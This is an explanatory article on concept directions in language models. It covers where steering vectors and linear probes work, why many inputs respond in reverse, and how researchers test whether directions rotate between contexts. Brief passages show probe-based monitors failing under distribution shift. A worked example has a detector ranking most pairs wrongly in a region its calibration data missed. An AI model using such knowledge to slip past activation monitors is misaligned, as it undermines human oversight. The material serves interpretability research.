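# Locally linear but globally inconsistent concept representations, and the reliability of steering vectors and probes

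## What a concept direction is, and how it can hold in one region and fail in another

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of a few thousand numbers. Much recent research looks for directions in activation space that stand for human concepts such as truth, refusal or deception. Researchers use these concept directions to read a model, by measuring how far an activation lies along the direction, and to control it, by pushing activations along the direction while the model runs. This practice is usually called representation engineering.

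The appeal is that none of this requires retraining the model, but a direction that works on one kind of text can weaken or even reverse on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists this brittleness among the main limits of steering. The cause may be the geometry of the concept itself or something else, and the difference matters for repairing the method.

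### Reading and steering with vectors

Most studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Here h denotes the activation at one layer and one token position.

A linear probe is a classifier that turns h into a score, w·h + b, which is a weighted sum of h's coordinates plus a constant. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, and a monitor built on the probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

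A simpler recipe is the difference in means: the average activation on examples with the concept, minus the average on examples without it. The result, v, can serve as a steering vector. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. For refusal, Barez and colleagues describe subtracting the average activation on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. Adding the resulting vector makes refusals more likely.

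The difference in means is the best choice in one sense. Suppose the examples come in matched pairs, h₊ with the concept and h₋ without it, and the goal is to find a single vector v that, when added to each h₋, brings it as close as possible to its partner on average. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean of the differences h₊ − h₋ minimises the expected squared error, which follows from setting the derivative, 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], to zero. But the guarantee covers only the average over the pairs. Some inputs may still be anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moves the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

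Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects. If one coordinate of every activation doubles, the matching entry of a steering vector must double too, while the matching probe weight must halve to keep the probe's score unchanged. A probe can also succeed on information that later layers never use, so detecting a concept well does not guarantee steering it well.

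Everything above depends on calibration data, the examples used to fit the direction, the steering strength or the alarm threshold. Distribution shift is any difference between those examples and the inputs the model receives in use.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The idea behind these methods is older than large language models. In early word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) traces the idea from these embeddings to Alain and Bengio (2016), who found that linear probes detected features such as the presence of a cat more easily the deeper the layer of a vision model. The early results were less general than they looked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes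 that the GloVe embeddings solved 75 percent of one set of word analogies but under 30 percent of a larger one.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding directions for some concepts, however many, doesn't establish how the model represents the rest.

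Even for a single concept, "represented as a direction" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims:

- Subspace: the differences within all pairs that vary only in the concept (king and queen, man and woman) lie along one common line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read off the concept's value.
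- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

Park and colleagues then show how the three claims connect. If the pairs share a direction among the vectors a model uses to score output words, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a linear function of the activation, and the same direction works for "reine" against "roi", up to a scale factor. With the right definition of angle, that direction also corresponds to one that steers. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs apply only to the last layer. Most probing and steering happens in the middle of the network, where no such theorem connects the three claims.

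The standard counterexample to the strong form is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in order around a circle. They argue that the circle is irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circle for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues note that the circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but no single direction captures it.

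Representation engineering does not need the strong form of the hypothesis. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) bases the practice on the hypothesis but acknowledges that not all representations are perfectly linear, and a method that steers refusal needs only refusal to be linear. The practice does need the direction found on the calibration data to still be the right one on later inputs, which neither form of the hypothesis states. Lee and colleagues would build this requirement into the hypothesis. They argue that a claim of linearity is true or false only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset, and that it must specify whether it concerns what a probe can decode or what the model uses. They cite a model that plays the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for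 "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 percent.

### A direction that depends on where the model is

A concept's direction can vary with the activation h, so it can be written as a function v(h), the unit vector along which a small step from h increases the concept most. The concept is locally linear in a region of activation space, or in a type of context, if v(h) stays nearly constant there. It is globally inconsistent if v(h), or the effect of moving along it, differs between regions.

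Local linearity alone is a weak claim, because any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough region. A concept direction's reliability depends on how large these regions are and whether the calibration data covered all the ones the model's activations will fall in.

In the extreme case, a concept's local directions cancel out completely, as they do for "one day later" when the weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle. The step from Tuesday to Wednesday points about 51 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday. Seven steps lead back to the starting day, so the seven vectors sum to zero. A difference in means computed over the whole week would therefore give no direction, even though the change is well defined on each day.

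Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, make this idea testable. They divide the inputs into regimes, such as handwritten digits and photographs of raised fingers, and ask whether the change from two to three has a consistent direction within each regime and whether that direction carries over to the others. When the direction is consistent within regimes but does not carry over, they call this fragmented linearity. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, go further and model the activation space of language models as a collection of regions, each with a centre and its own local directions. Such variation can still be orderly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) argues that a concept's representations shift with context while the relations among them stay consistent.

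Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has two regions, A and B. The concept's direction is (1, 0) in A and (−0.5, 0.87) in B, 120 degrees away. If we compute the difference in means from equally many pairs in each region, the two directions partly cancel, leaving the vector (0.25, 0.43), which has length 0.5. Adding this vector to an activation in either region moves it 0.25 along that region's concept direction, while the region's own unit vector would move it by 1. It also moves the activation 0.43 perpendicular to that direction, which changes whatever else the model represents there.

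This vector is the best single least-squares fit to the pairs, but it still leaves three quarters of the squared error. Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve the problem, because at α = 4 the activation moves the full distance of 1 along the concept in A and B but also moves 1.73 sideways.

Now suppose that, in use, the model's activations fall in a region C that the calibration data did not cover, where the concept's direction is (0, −1). There the average vector moves the activation 0.43 backwards, or 1.73 backwards with α = 4. Every input in C is anti-steerable, and the stronger setting that helped in A and B makes steering worse in C.

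A probe along the same averaged direction has the same problem. For the table, we assume that activations with and without the concept differ by one unit along the region's own direction, and that each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 around its mean in every direction.

| Region | Its own direction | Movement from the average vector (α = 1) | AUROC, region's own direction | AUROC, averaged direction |
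|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| C | (0, −1) | −0.43 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Someone who tested the detector only in A and B would find it mediocre but might well accept it. In C, it ranks nearly nine in ten pairs in the wrong order, even though the concept is just as easy to read there as elsewhere.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

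An operator can see that a vector has stopped steering, or that a monitor now misses what it used to catch, but not why. One possible cause is rotation, as in the example above. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) use the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of small changes in an activation on the model's outputs, and find that the direction which best promotes a concept does vary with context. The remedy for rotation is a different vector for each region. There are at least three other possible causes, and for those a new vector per region is either the wrong fix or unnecessary.

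Even where a concept's direction stays the same, the model's response to it can change, because later layers may amplify a push in one place and dampen it in another. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle of weekdays in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. In Llama and Mistral, the pattern appeared whether they pushed along the circle, outwards from it or at right angles to it, so the choice of direction does not explain it. They interpret this as evidence for seven separate states instead of a continuous ring, though the scores of the weekday words themselves explain much of the effect. An operator facing this failure needs a different steering strength, and re-estimating the vector would help little.

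A probe may also fail simply because its scores have shifted relative to a fixed threshold. If a new topic or format adds the same vector c to every activation, every score shifts by w·c. Suppose harmless inputs used to score around 0 and harmful ones around 1, and the probe flags scores above 0.5. A shift of 0.6 makes it flag most harmless inputs. The probe still ranks the new inputs as well as it ranked the old ones, so its AUROC on them is unchanged. Adjusting the constant b fixes the problem.

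Gupta and colleagues found shifts of this sort in excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. They swapped in each of the other six days and compared the activations. Across excerpts, activations for the same weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting the movement that all seven days shared within an excerpt reduced the spread to 0.23, so context mostly moved the whole circle without rotating it. Such a move doesn't affect the difference between two days, because the shared part cancels, but it can change the output of a probe with a fixed threshold.

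The last possibility is that the direction tracked a different, correlated concept all along. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French. If the French texts in the calibration data are disproportionately about men, the probe can pick up maleness as part of its evidence for French, and it will then do worse on French texts about women. This can happen even though the model's direction for French may be the same everywhere. Fixing the probe requires calibration data in which the two concepts are uncorrelated.

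A correlated concept is hard to distinguish from true rotation because both leave the old probe with a poor AUROC on the new data, and in both cases a newly fitted probe points in a different direction. One test is to fit a single probe to the old and new data together. If it fails where separate probes succeed, rotation is the more likely explanation. Success is harder to interpret, because one direction can separate the concept in both regions even when the concept's direction differs between them. In the worked example, the direction (0.5, 0.87) separates the concept in both A and B with half the margin, and would do so almost perfectly if the activations scattered very little. Sonthalia and colleagues make the general point that a concept can be linearly separable without having a consistent direction.

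### Why a low cosine need not mean rotation

A natural test for rotation is to estimate a direction in each region and compute the cosine similarity of the estimates, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A value near 0 is not enough to show rotation, because noisy estimates of the same direction can also lie almost at right angles.

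Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the true difference between having the concept and lacking it is a vector of length 1, and each pair of examples adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. That sounds small. But the noise in a single pair has a squared length of about 4,096 × 0.01, or 41, so it is more than six times as long as the signal. Averaging over n pairs divides the squared length of the noise by n. Two independent estimates still share only the true vector, so their expected cosine is roughly

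1 / (1 + 41/n)

With 10 pairs per estimate, this cosine is about 0.2 (an angle of 79 degrees), even though both are estimates of the same direction. It rises to 0.71 with 100 pairs and 0.96 with 1,000. Real noise is probably less evenly spread over the coordinates, and the numbers will differ from model to model. But if a study fits directions on a few dozen examples and reports low cosines between contexts, the low values may be mostly due to the small sample size.

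Comparing two estimates from separate examples of the same region, each using as many pairs as the estimates in the main comparison, shows how high the cosine between regions could have been. If the two estimates have a cosine of only 0.2, then a cosine of 0.2 between regions is no evidence of rotation, but a cosine of 0.02 is. It also helps to know what cosine to expect by chance. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 is far above chance even when it looks like near-independence.

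Even without noise, the angle between two vectors depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first coordinate by a factor of three makes their cosine 0.8. Park and colleagues show that such a stretch at the last layer can leave all the model's predictions unchanged if the vectors for the output words change to compensate. Training therefore does not determine a single correct notion of angle at that layer. Yao and colleagues conclude more generally that the hypothesis itself does not require angles, and that using a cosine as evidence for it adds an assumption about geometry.

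Sonthalia and colleagues checked for noise when comparing regimes. They matched images within each regime into approximate pairs, then compared each pair's difference with the average of the other pairs in that regime and with the average from another regime. Random pairs gave the chance baseline. For the change from two to three, one vision model trained on labelled images had cosines of 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Between regimes, the cosines that could be distinguished from chance were 0.03 to 0.05, a gap far too wide for noisy pairs to explain. In SigLIP, a model trained on images together with text, the cosines between regimes ranged from 0.17 to 0.54.

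Across all 46 models, the direction from two to three beat the random baseline within every regime but in only 47 percent of comparisons between regimes. The between-regime figure was 18 percent for "dry" to "wet" and 82 percent for "ancient" to "modern". Models with stronger directions within regimes also tended to share them more between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that language models may have an easier task, because the phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share a symbol, while pictures of the two share almost nothing.

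## Steering vectors on multiple-choice behaviours: average success and reversed inputs

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to check whether a steering vector works on every input or only on average, because the scores of two answer tokens show which answer the model prefers. These tests usually use contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2023. It computes the steering vector as a difference in means over unusually closely matched pairs.

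### How contrastive activation addition works

Suppose the behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards. One question offers 100 dollars after a week as option A, or 10 dollars right now as option B. The researcher then does the following:

1. Write the question out twice, and end one copy with the letter that matches the behaviour (B) and the other with the letter that doesn't (A).
2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
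3. Subtract the non-matching activation from the matching one.
4. Repeat for a few hundred questions and average the differences. The average is the steering vector v.
5. On a new question with no answer filled in, add αv to the activation at the same layer while the model chooses.

The two copies differ only in the answer letter, so the topic and wording of the question mostly cancel in step 3. The remaining difference reflects both the letter itself and what choosing that letter means for this question. Researchers vary which letter matches the behaviour so that the effect of the letter itself cancels in the average, but that effect remains in the individual differences.

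Implementations differ in the token positions at which they add the vector. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* adds it at the last token, while *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes adding it at every position during generation. The choice matters little when a test uses only the first answer token, but more in long texts.

### Average effects hide reversed inputs

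Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions written by a language model. The collection has 1,000 questions for each trait, and the traits range from political views and interest in music to power-seeking. The researchers built each vector from 40 percent of a dataset and tested it on 50 percent, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

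Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(non-matching answer)

Steerability measures how strongly a steering vector shifts the log-odds of the answer that matches the behaviour against the other answer. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to these log-odds at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 1 means that each extra unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

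Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset. The inputs tended to form a single broad cluster in datasets where the typical effect was large, and more often split into two where it was small, sometimes with one cluster showing negative steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted an input as anti-steerable if adding the vector at strength 1 lowered m. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Yet the average effect across datasets was 1.30 logits in the intended direction, enough to multiply the odds by 3.7.

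The count of anti-steerable inputs includes reversals of any size. If m falls from 5 to 4.5, the input is counted even though the model still picks the matching answer. So a third of inputs being anti-steerable doesn't mean steering flipped a third of the answers the wrong way.

The same behaviours were hard to steer in both of Tan and colleagues' models. They ranked the datasets by steerability in each model and found a Spearman correlation of 0.77 between the rankings (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order). Checks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B also gave high correlations. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but it could come from poor questions or from different models representing the behaviour in a similarly awkward way.

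### The pull of an answer letter

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors were steering towards an answer token instead of a behaviour. They split the test inputs by whether the answer matching the behaviour was A or B and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", by which word matched. Average steerability often differed greatly between these groups, even though the data used to construct the vectors was balanced across them. Models were usually easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No", while the letter that was easier to steer towards varied by dataset.

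This can reverse the effect on half of the inputs. Suppose a vector strengthens the behaviour by 0.3 logits but also pulls the model towards B by 1 logit, whatever the question. Then m rises by 1.3 when B is the matching answer and falls by 0.7 when A is. The average effect is still positive, at 0.3, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable and the effects form two clusters, even if the behaviour's own direction is the same for every input.

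This differs from language models' tendency to favour a particular option, which affects m before any steering. Correcting the unsteered scores would not remove the 1-logit pull, which is part of the change the vector causes. The answer token explained much of the variation in steerability in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

### Vectors under changed prompts

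The tests so far used the same kind of prompt to build and test a vector. Tan and colleagues then added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). For a dataset on whether the model thinks humans are watching it, they told the model in one version that humans were watching and in another that they were not.

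Datasets that were steerable under the original prompts usually remained steerable under changed prompts. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, a rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every effect shrank by half. On average, steerability was lower under changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

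Tan and colleagues measured how well a vector transfers to a new prompt by dividing its steerability there by that of a vector built under the new prompt. This ratio tended to be lower when the model's unsteered answers differed more between the two settings, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The cosine similarity between the two settings' vectors was also lower when the unsteered answers differed more, and this correlation was stronger (−0.63 and −0.86).

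This is the study's most direct evidence that a behaviour's estimated direction depends on context. Each vector averages about 400 pairs, and sampling noise has no obvious reason to vary with the model's unsteered behaviour. The result is also a practical problem for steering, because vectors transfer worse to prompts under which the model behaves differently, and people often want to steer a model because it is not behaving as they wish.

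Tan and colleagues treat transfer to new settings as a test of whether a direction holds only locally, but a failure to transfer could also mean that the method extracted the wrong direction.

### Agreement between pairs predicts steering success

Braun and colleagues tried to predict which behaviours would steer well using only the data used to build the steering vectors. Their first measure, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each of 250 training pairs.

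Mean agreement fell steadily from 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets to 0.19 in the six least steerable. Agreement can be measured without steering, yet across all 36 datasets it correlated strongly with the average steering effect (rank correlation 0.76) and with the share of anti-steerable inputs (−0.78).

The second measure asks how well the vector separates the matching activations from the non-matching ones. Braun and colleagues projected both groups onto the line through their means and computed

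d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the projected means and σ₊² and σ₋² the variances. A d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92 if both groups are normally distributed with equal variance. Datasets with higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.71 with directional agreement. The measures overlap but are not identical. Differences in topic between questions cancel within each pair, so they need not lower the agreement, but they can spread out the two groups and lower d′.

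In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, Braun (2025) found that individual activation differences had broadly similar lengths across datasets, but the steering vectors did not, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

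At a strength of 1, a dataset with low agreement gets a shorter vector and therefore a smaller push, so part of the 0.76 correlation is almost guaranteed by the method. The correlation with anti-steerable inputs is more informative, because a shorter vector weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

The thesis also reports that two trained linear classifiers could separate the matching and non-matching activations with little overlap, even for behaviours that steered poorly. But Braun trained and scored the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. The result is therefore little evidence that these behaviours have a good linear direction which the difference in means misses.

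### Seven ways to build the same vector

If poor training prompts cause the unreliability, better ones should reduce it. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which used different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples of it. When a prompt had no filled-in answer, they recorded activations at its last token, and the contrast came from the instruction or examples. They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions.

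| Prompts used to build the vector | Average effect (logits) | Anti-steerable, all 36 datasets | Anti-steerable, six most steerable datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (the standard method) | 1.30 | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 9.5% |
| Examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 11.7% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 10.3% |
| Answer and instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 16.8% |
| Answer and examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 22.5% |
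| Answer, instruction and examples | 0.58 | 42.8% | 22.3% |

Braun and colleagues conclude that no prompt type is clearly best, which is fair if one considers the average effect and the anti-steerable share together. However, adding a filled-in answer to any of the three types without one raised the anti-steerable share by 8 to 13 percentage points. This suggests that the answer token contaminates the vector, but leaving out the answer also moves the recording to the position where the model makes its choice, so the comparison does not isolate the token's effect. Even the best prompt type left 29 percent of inputs anti-steerable.

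The vectors pointed in quite different directions. Average cosines between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and the standard vector had a cosine of 0.16 with the one built from instructions. Still, vectors from different prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations often above 0.8.

The vectors agreed much less about individual inputs. Braun's thesis reports mixed per-input correlations, some of them negative, so an input that one vector pushes the wrong way may respond correctly to another vector for the same behaviour. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on both the input and the vector, and a list of "difficult" inputs compiled with one vector may not apply to another.

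### What low agreement does and does not establish

Braun interprets low agreement as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well. If the behaviour's direction rotated between contexts, agreement would be low because pairs from different regions would have different directions. But at least three other explanations also fit, and these studies control for some of them better than others.

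Sampling noise is the easiest to rule out as the main cause because, as in the earlier calculation, averaging over enough pairs removes most of it. If the differences were pure noise, the mean cosine between 250 of them and their average would be about 1/√250, or 0.06. It was 0.19 even in the least steerable group. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with a vector from 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which raises these cosines somewhat, but not enough for sampling noise to explain cosines as low as 0.07 between prompt types.

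The answer token is harder to dismiss. Write each pair's difference as u + a when one token matches the behaviour and u − a when the other does, where u is the behaviour's direction and a is the difference between the two tokens. With equal numbers of each, the average is exactly u. If a is perpendicular to u, the cosine between any single difference and the average is

|u| / √(|u|² + |a|²)

This is 0.45 when a is twice as long as u, and 0.20 when it is five times as long. So a behaviour whose direction never changes can produce nearly the whole range that Braun and colleagues observed.

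Some of Braun's results are consistent with this. For the dataset ranked 34th of 36, standard vectors built from small samples of pairs had an average cosine of 0.19 with the full-data vector, with a standard deviation of 0.65. A standard deviation this large means that some samples gave vectors close to the full-data vector and others gave nearly opposite ones, whereas noise spread over thousands of dimensions would give similar cosines. This split would be expected if small samples contained more pairs of one answer than the other. When instructions replaced filled-in answers, the average rose to 0.99 and the standard deviation fell to 0.01.

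That comparison also weakens the case that agreement between samples causes good steering. Every pair in the instruction version contrasts the same two instructions, so the pairs' differences are bound to be similar. Consistency between samples rose to between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 36 datasets, but the anti-steerable share fell only from 33.2 to 29.2 percent. High agreement can mean only that the training prompts are uniform. Even with the standard prompts, the dataset ranked 32nd had a consistency of 0.90, the same as the dataset ranked first. Braun acknowledges that the results are correlations and do not establish a cause.

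Tan and colleagues' split by answer token is the better control, because it measures the token's effect on steering itself. Splitting the training pairs the same way would help show whether the token also affects their agreement. If the cosines are high among pairs where "Yes" matches the behaviour and among pairs where "No" does, but low between the two groups, the answer token probably causes the disagreement. If they are also low within each group, something else must be causing disagreement too.

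Neither study controls for the possibility that a dataset mixes several behaviours. Someone might accept physical force to prevent a murder but not to enforce a tax, and a set of questions about "force for benevolent goals" could include both. Tan and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that the datasets may be too small or of poor quality. Braun and colleagues also say the training data may be at fault, but the thesis concludes that better training data cannot solve the problem. The seven prompt types do not support that stronger claim, because they all reuse the same questions, and if those questions mix two behaviours, every version of the vector will too.

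The best evidence for rotation in these studies comes from comparing vectors between prompt settings, not from the low agreement within datasets. To find rotation within a dataset, researchers would have to group the inputs by context, estimate a direction for each group, and check whether it steers held-out inputs from that group better than the shared vector does.

### From answer letters to free text

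In practice, people mostly want to steer the text a model writes rather than its answers to multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because they can be scored more objectively than free text. In support, they cite earlier findings that the two kinds of test generally agree, and that a model that starts its response with an option's letter usually continues in line with that option. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 score free-text responses for seven behaviours, and found meaningful average effects in those responses as well.

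This supports carrying over to free text the broad conclusion that steering can work on average, but not the figure of one third. Free text has no answer letter to bias the model, which removes one source of reversals. But the vector acts over hundreds of tokens while the context changes, and it can make the writing worse as well as fail to change the behaviour.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) describes the effectiveness of steering vectors in free text as largely unexplored. It tests control of topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in written summaries. In posts about the results, Braun (2025) reported that steering strengths above 2 gave more control but made the summaries less fluent, less varied and less faithful to the source text. A moderate strength combined with a suitable prompt gave the best balance between control and quality. Increasing a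 vector's strength therefore won't always make up for a weak effect in a multiple-choice test.

Another limitation is that most of the detailed results above come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially between models. Steering methods are also hard to compare because, according to *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, researchers often don't test new methods on common benchmarks or on the datasets used in earlier work.

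## Measuring the best direction separately in each context

A steering vector averaged over hundreds of pairs can't show whether the best direction was the same for every pair. Shafran and Geva instead use the model's derivatives to compute the direction that best promotes a concept at a single activation, then compare the results for the same concept in different texts. This is the most direct test of rotation so far, but it measures the directions that promote a concept in the output, which may differ from the directions in which the model encodes it.

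### From a push to a change in probability

Shafran and Geva define a concept by a list of tokens that express it. For refusal, the list would include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. If p is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, r·p is the total probability of the tokens on the list. They then derive how much adding a small vector v to the activation h changes this total.

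1. The push changes the logits by approximately u = Jv. The Jacobian J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of h, so uᵢ is the change in token i's logit.
2. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, responds only to differences between logits. Its derivative gives Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū is the average logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.
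3. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives Σ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū). This is the covariance between r and u, again with each token weighted by its probability.
4. A covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

gain in concept words ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how much the push changes the output. It is zero if the push raises every logit by the same amount, because the probabilities then don't change.

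Responsiveness, σₚ(r), measures whether the concept's words can gain probability in this context. If those words have total probability q, σₚ(r) equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and only 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand. It is also small when the words already have nearly all the probability. The formula does not depend on the direction v, so no choice of direction can increase responsiveness.

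Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the push favours the concept's words over the others. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the push makes the concept less likely.

### The coloured boxes

Shafran and Geva illustrate the factors with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 70 percent, "green" 20 percent and "red" 10 percent (these numbers are invented). If the concept is just the word "green", responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Here are two possible pushes:

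| Change in logits (blue, green, red) | Capacity | Alignment | Change in the probability of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.04 | 1 | +0.016 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.11 | −0.59 | −0.026 |

Both pushes raise the logit of "green" by the same amount. The second has almost three times the capacity, but it raises the logit of "blue" even more, so the probability of "green" falls. Someone who looked only at the logit of "green" would think both pushes worked.

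In the real experiment, Shafran and Geva added a difference-in-means vector for green at one position of the prompt at a time and measured the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word after the prompt. Adding the vector at an earlier position can affect this prediction because later positions use information from earlier ones through attention. They measured the same prediction in every case, so the responsiveness is the same and only capacity and alignment can vary.

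Within a single prompt, the same vector's alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the last position, seven positions later. The last position had the highest capacity, but the first-order effect was 3.2 times as large at "green". Shafran and Geva describe the capacity at the last position as more than three times that of earlier ones. The other figures imply a ratio of only about two for "green" (0.88/0.14 is 6.3, and 6.3/3.2 is 2.0), so the larger ratio presumably applies to other positions.

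### Most pushes change little

For the main experiments, Shafran and Geva used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and took activations at about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent of each model's depth. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. A language model completed each of 304 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once without a concept. The word lists came from these completions, as did the examples used to fit difference-in-means vectors and linear probes.

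The first test was whether capacity predicts the effect of actual steering. The square of the capacity is vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ and F is the matrix of softmax derivatives, diag(p) − ppᵀ. This gives a prediction of the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the original and steered outputs. The predictions closely matched the measured values for 64 random directions at steering strengths from 0.3 to 128.

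Very few directions had much capacity. Shafran and Geva counted them using (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. This formula gives k if k directions matter equally and the others not at all. The median count was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or roughly 1 percent of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13. The directions with the most capacity also vary with the context.

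Difference-in-means vectors had 90 percent more capacity than random directions of the same length, while linear probes had only 38 percent more. This fits the earlier point that a probe can predict accurately from information that later layers don't use.

Responsiveness was also a tight limit. Shafran and Geva found that, as long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability gained during steering went to the 2.5 percent of tokens that were most likely before steering. Random directions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the context imposes this limit, not the choice of vector. This is unsurprising given how the softmax works. Raising a word's probability from 0.01 percent to 10 percent requires raising its logit by about 7 relative to the others, and a push that strong usually damages the rest of the text.

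### Directions that do not carry over

To test for rotation, Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for each concept at up to 16 positions in each of eight neutral texts. Their formula is

v*(h) ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ JᵀFr

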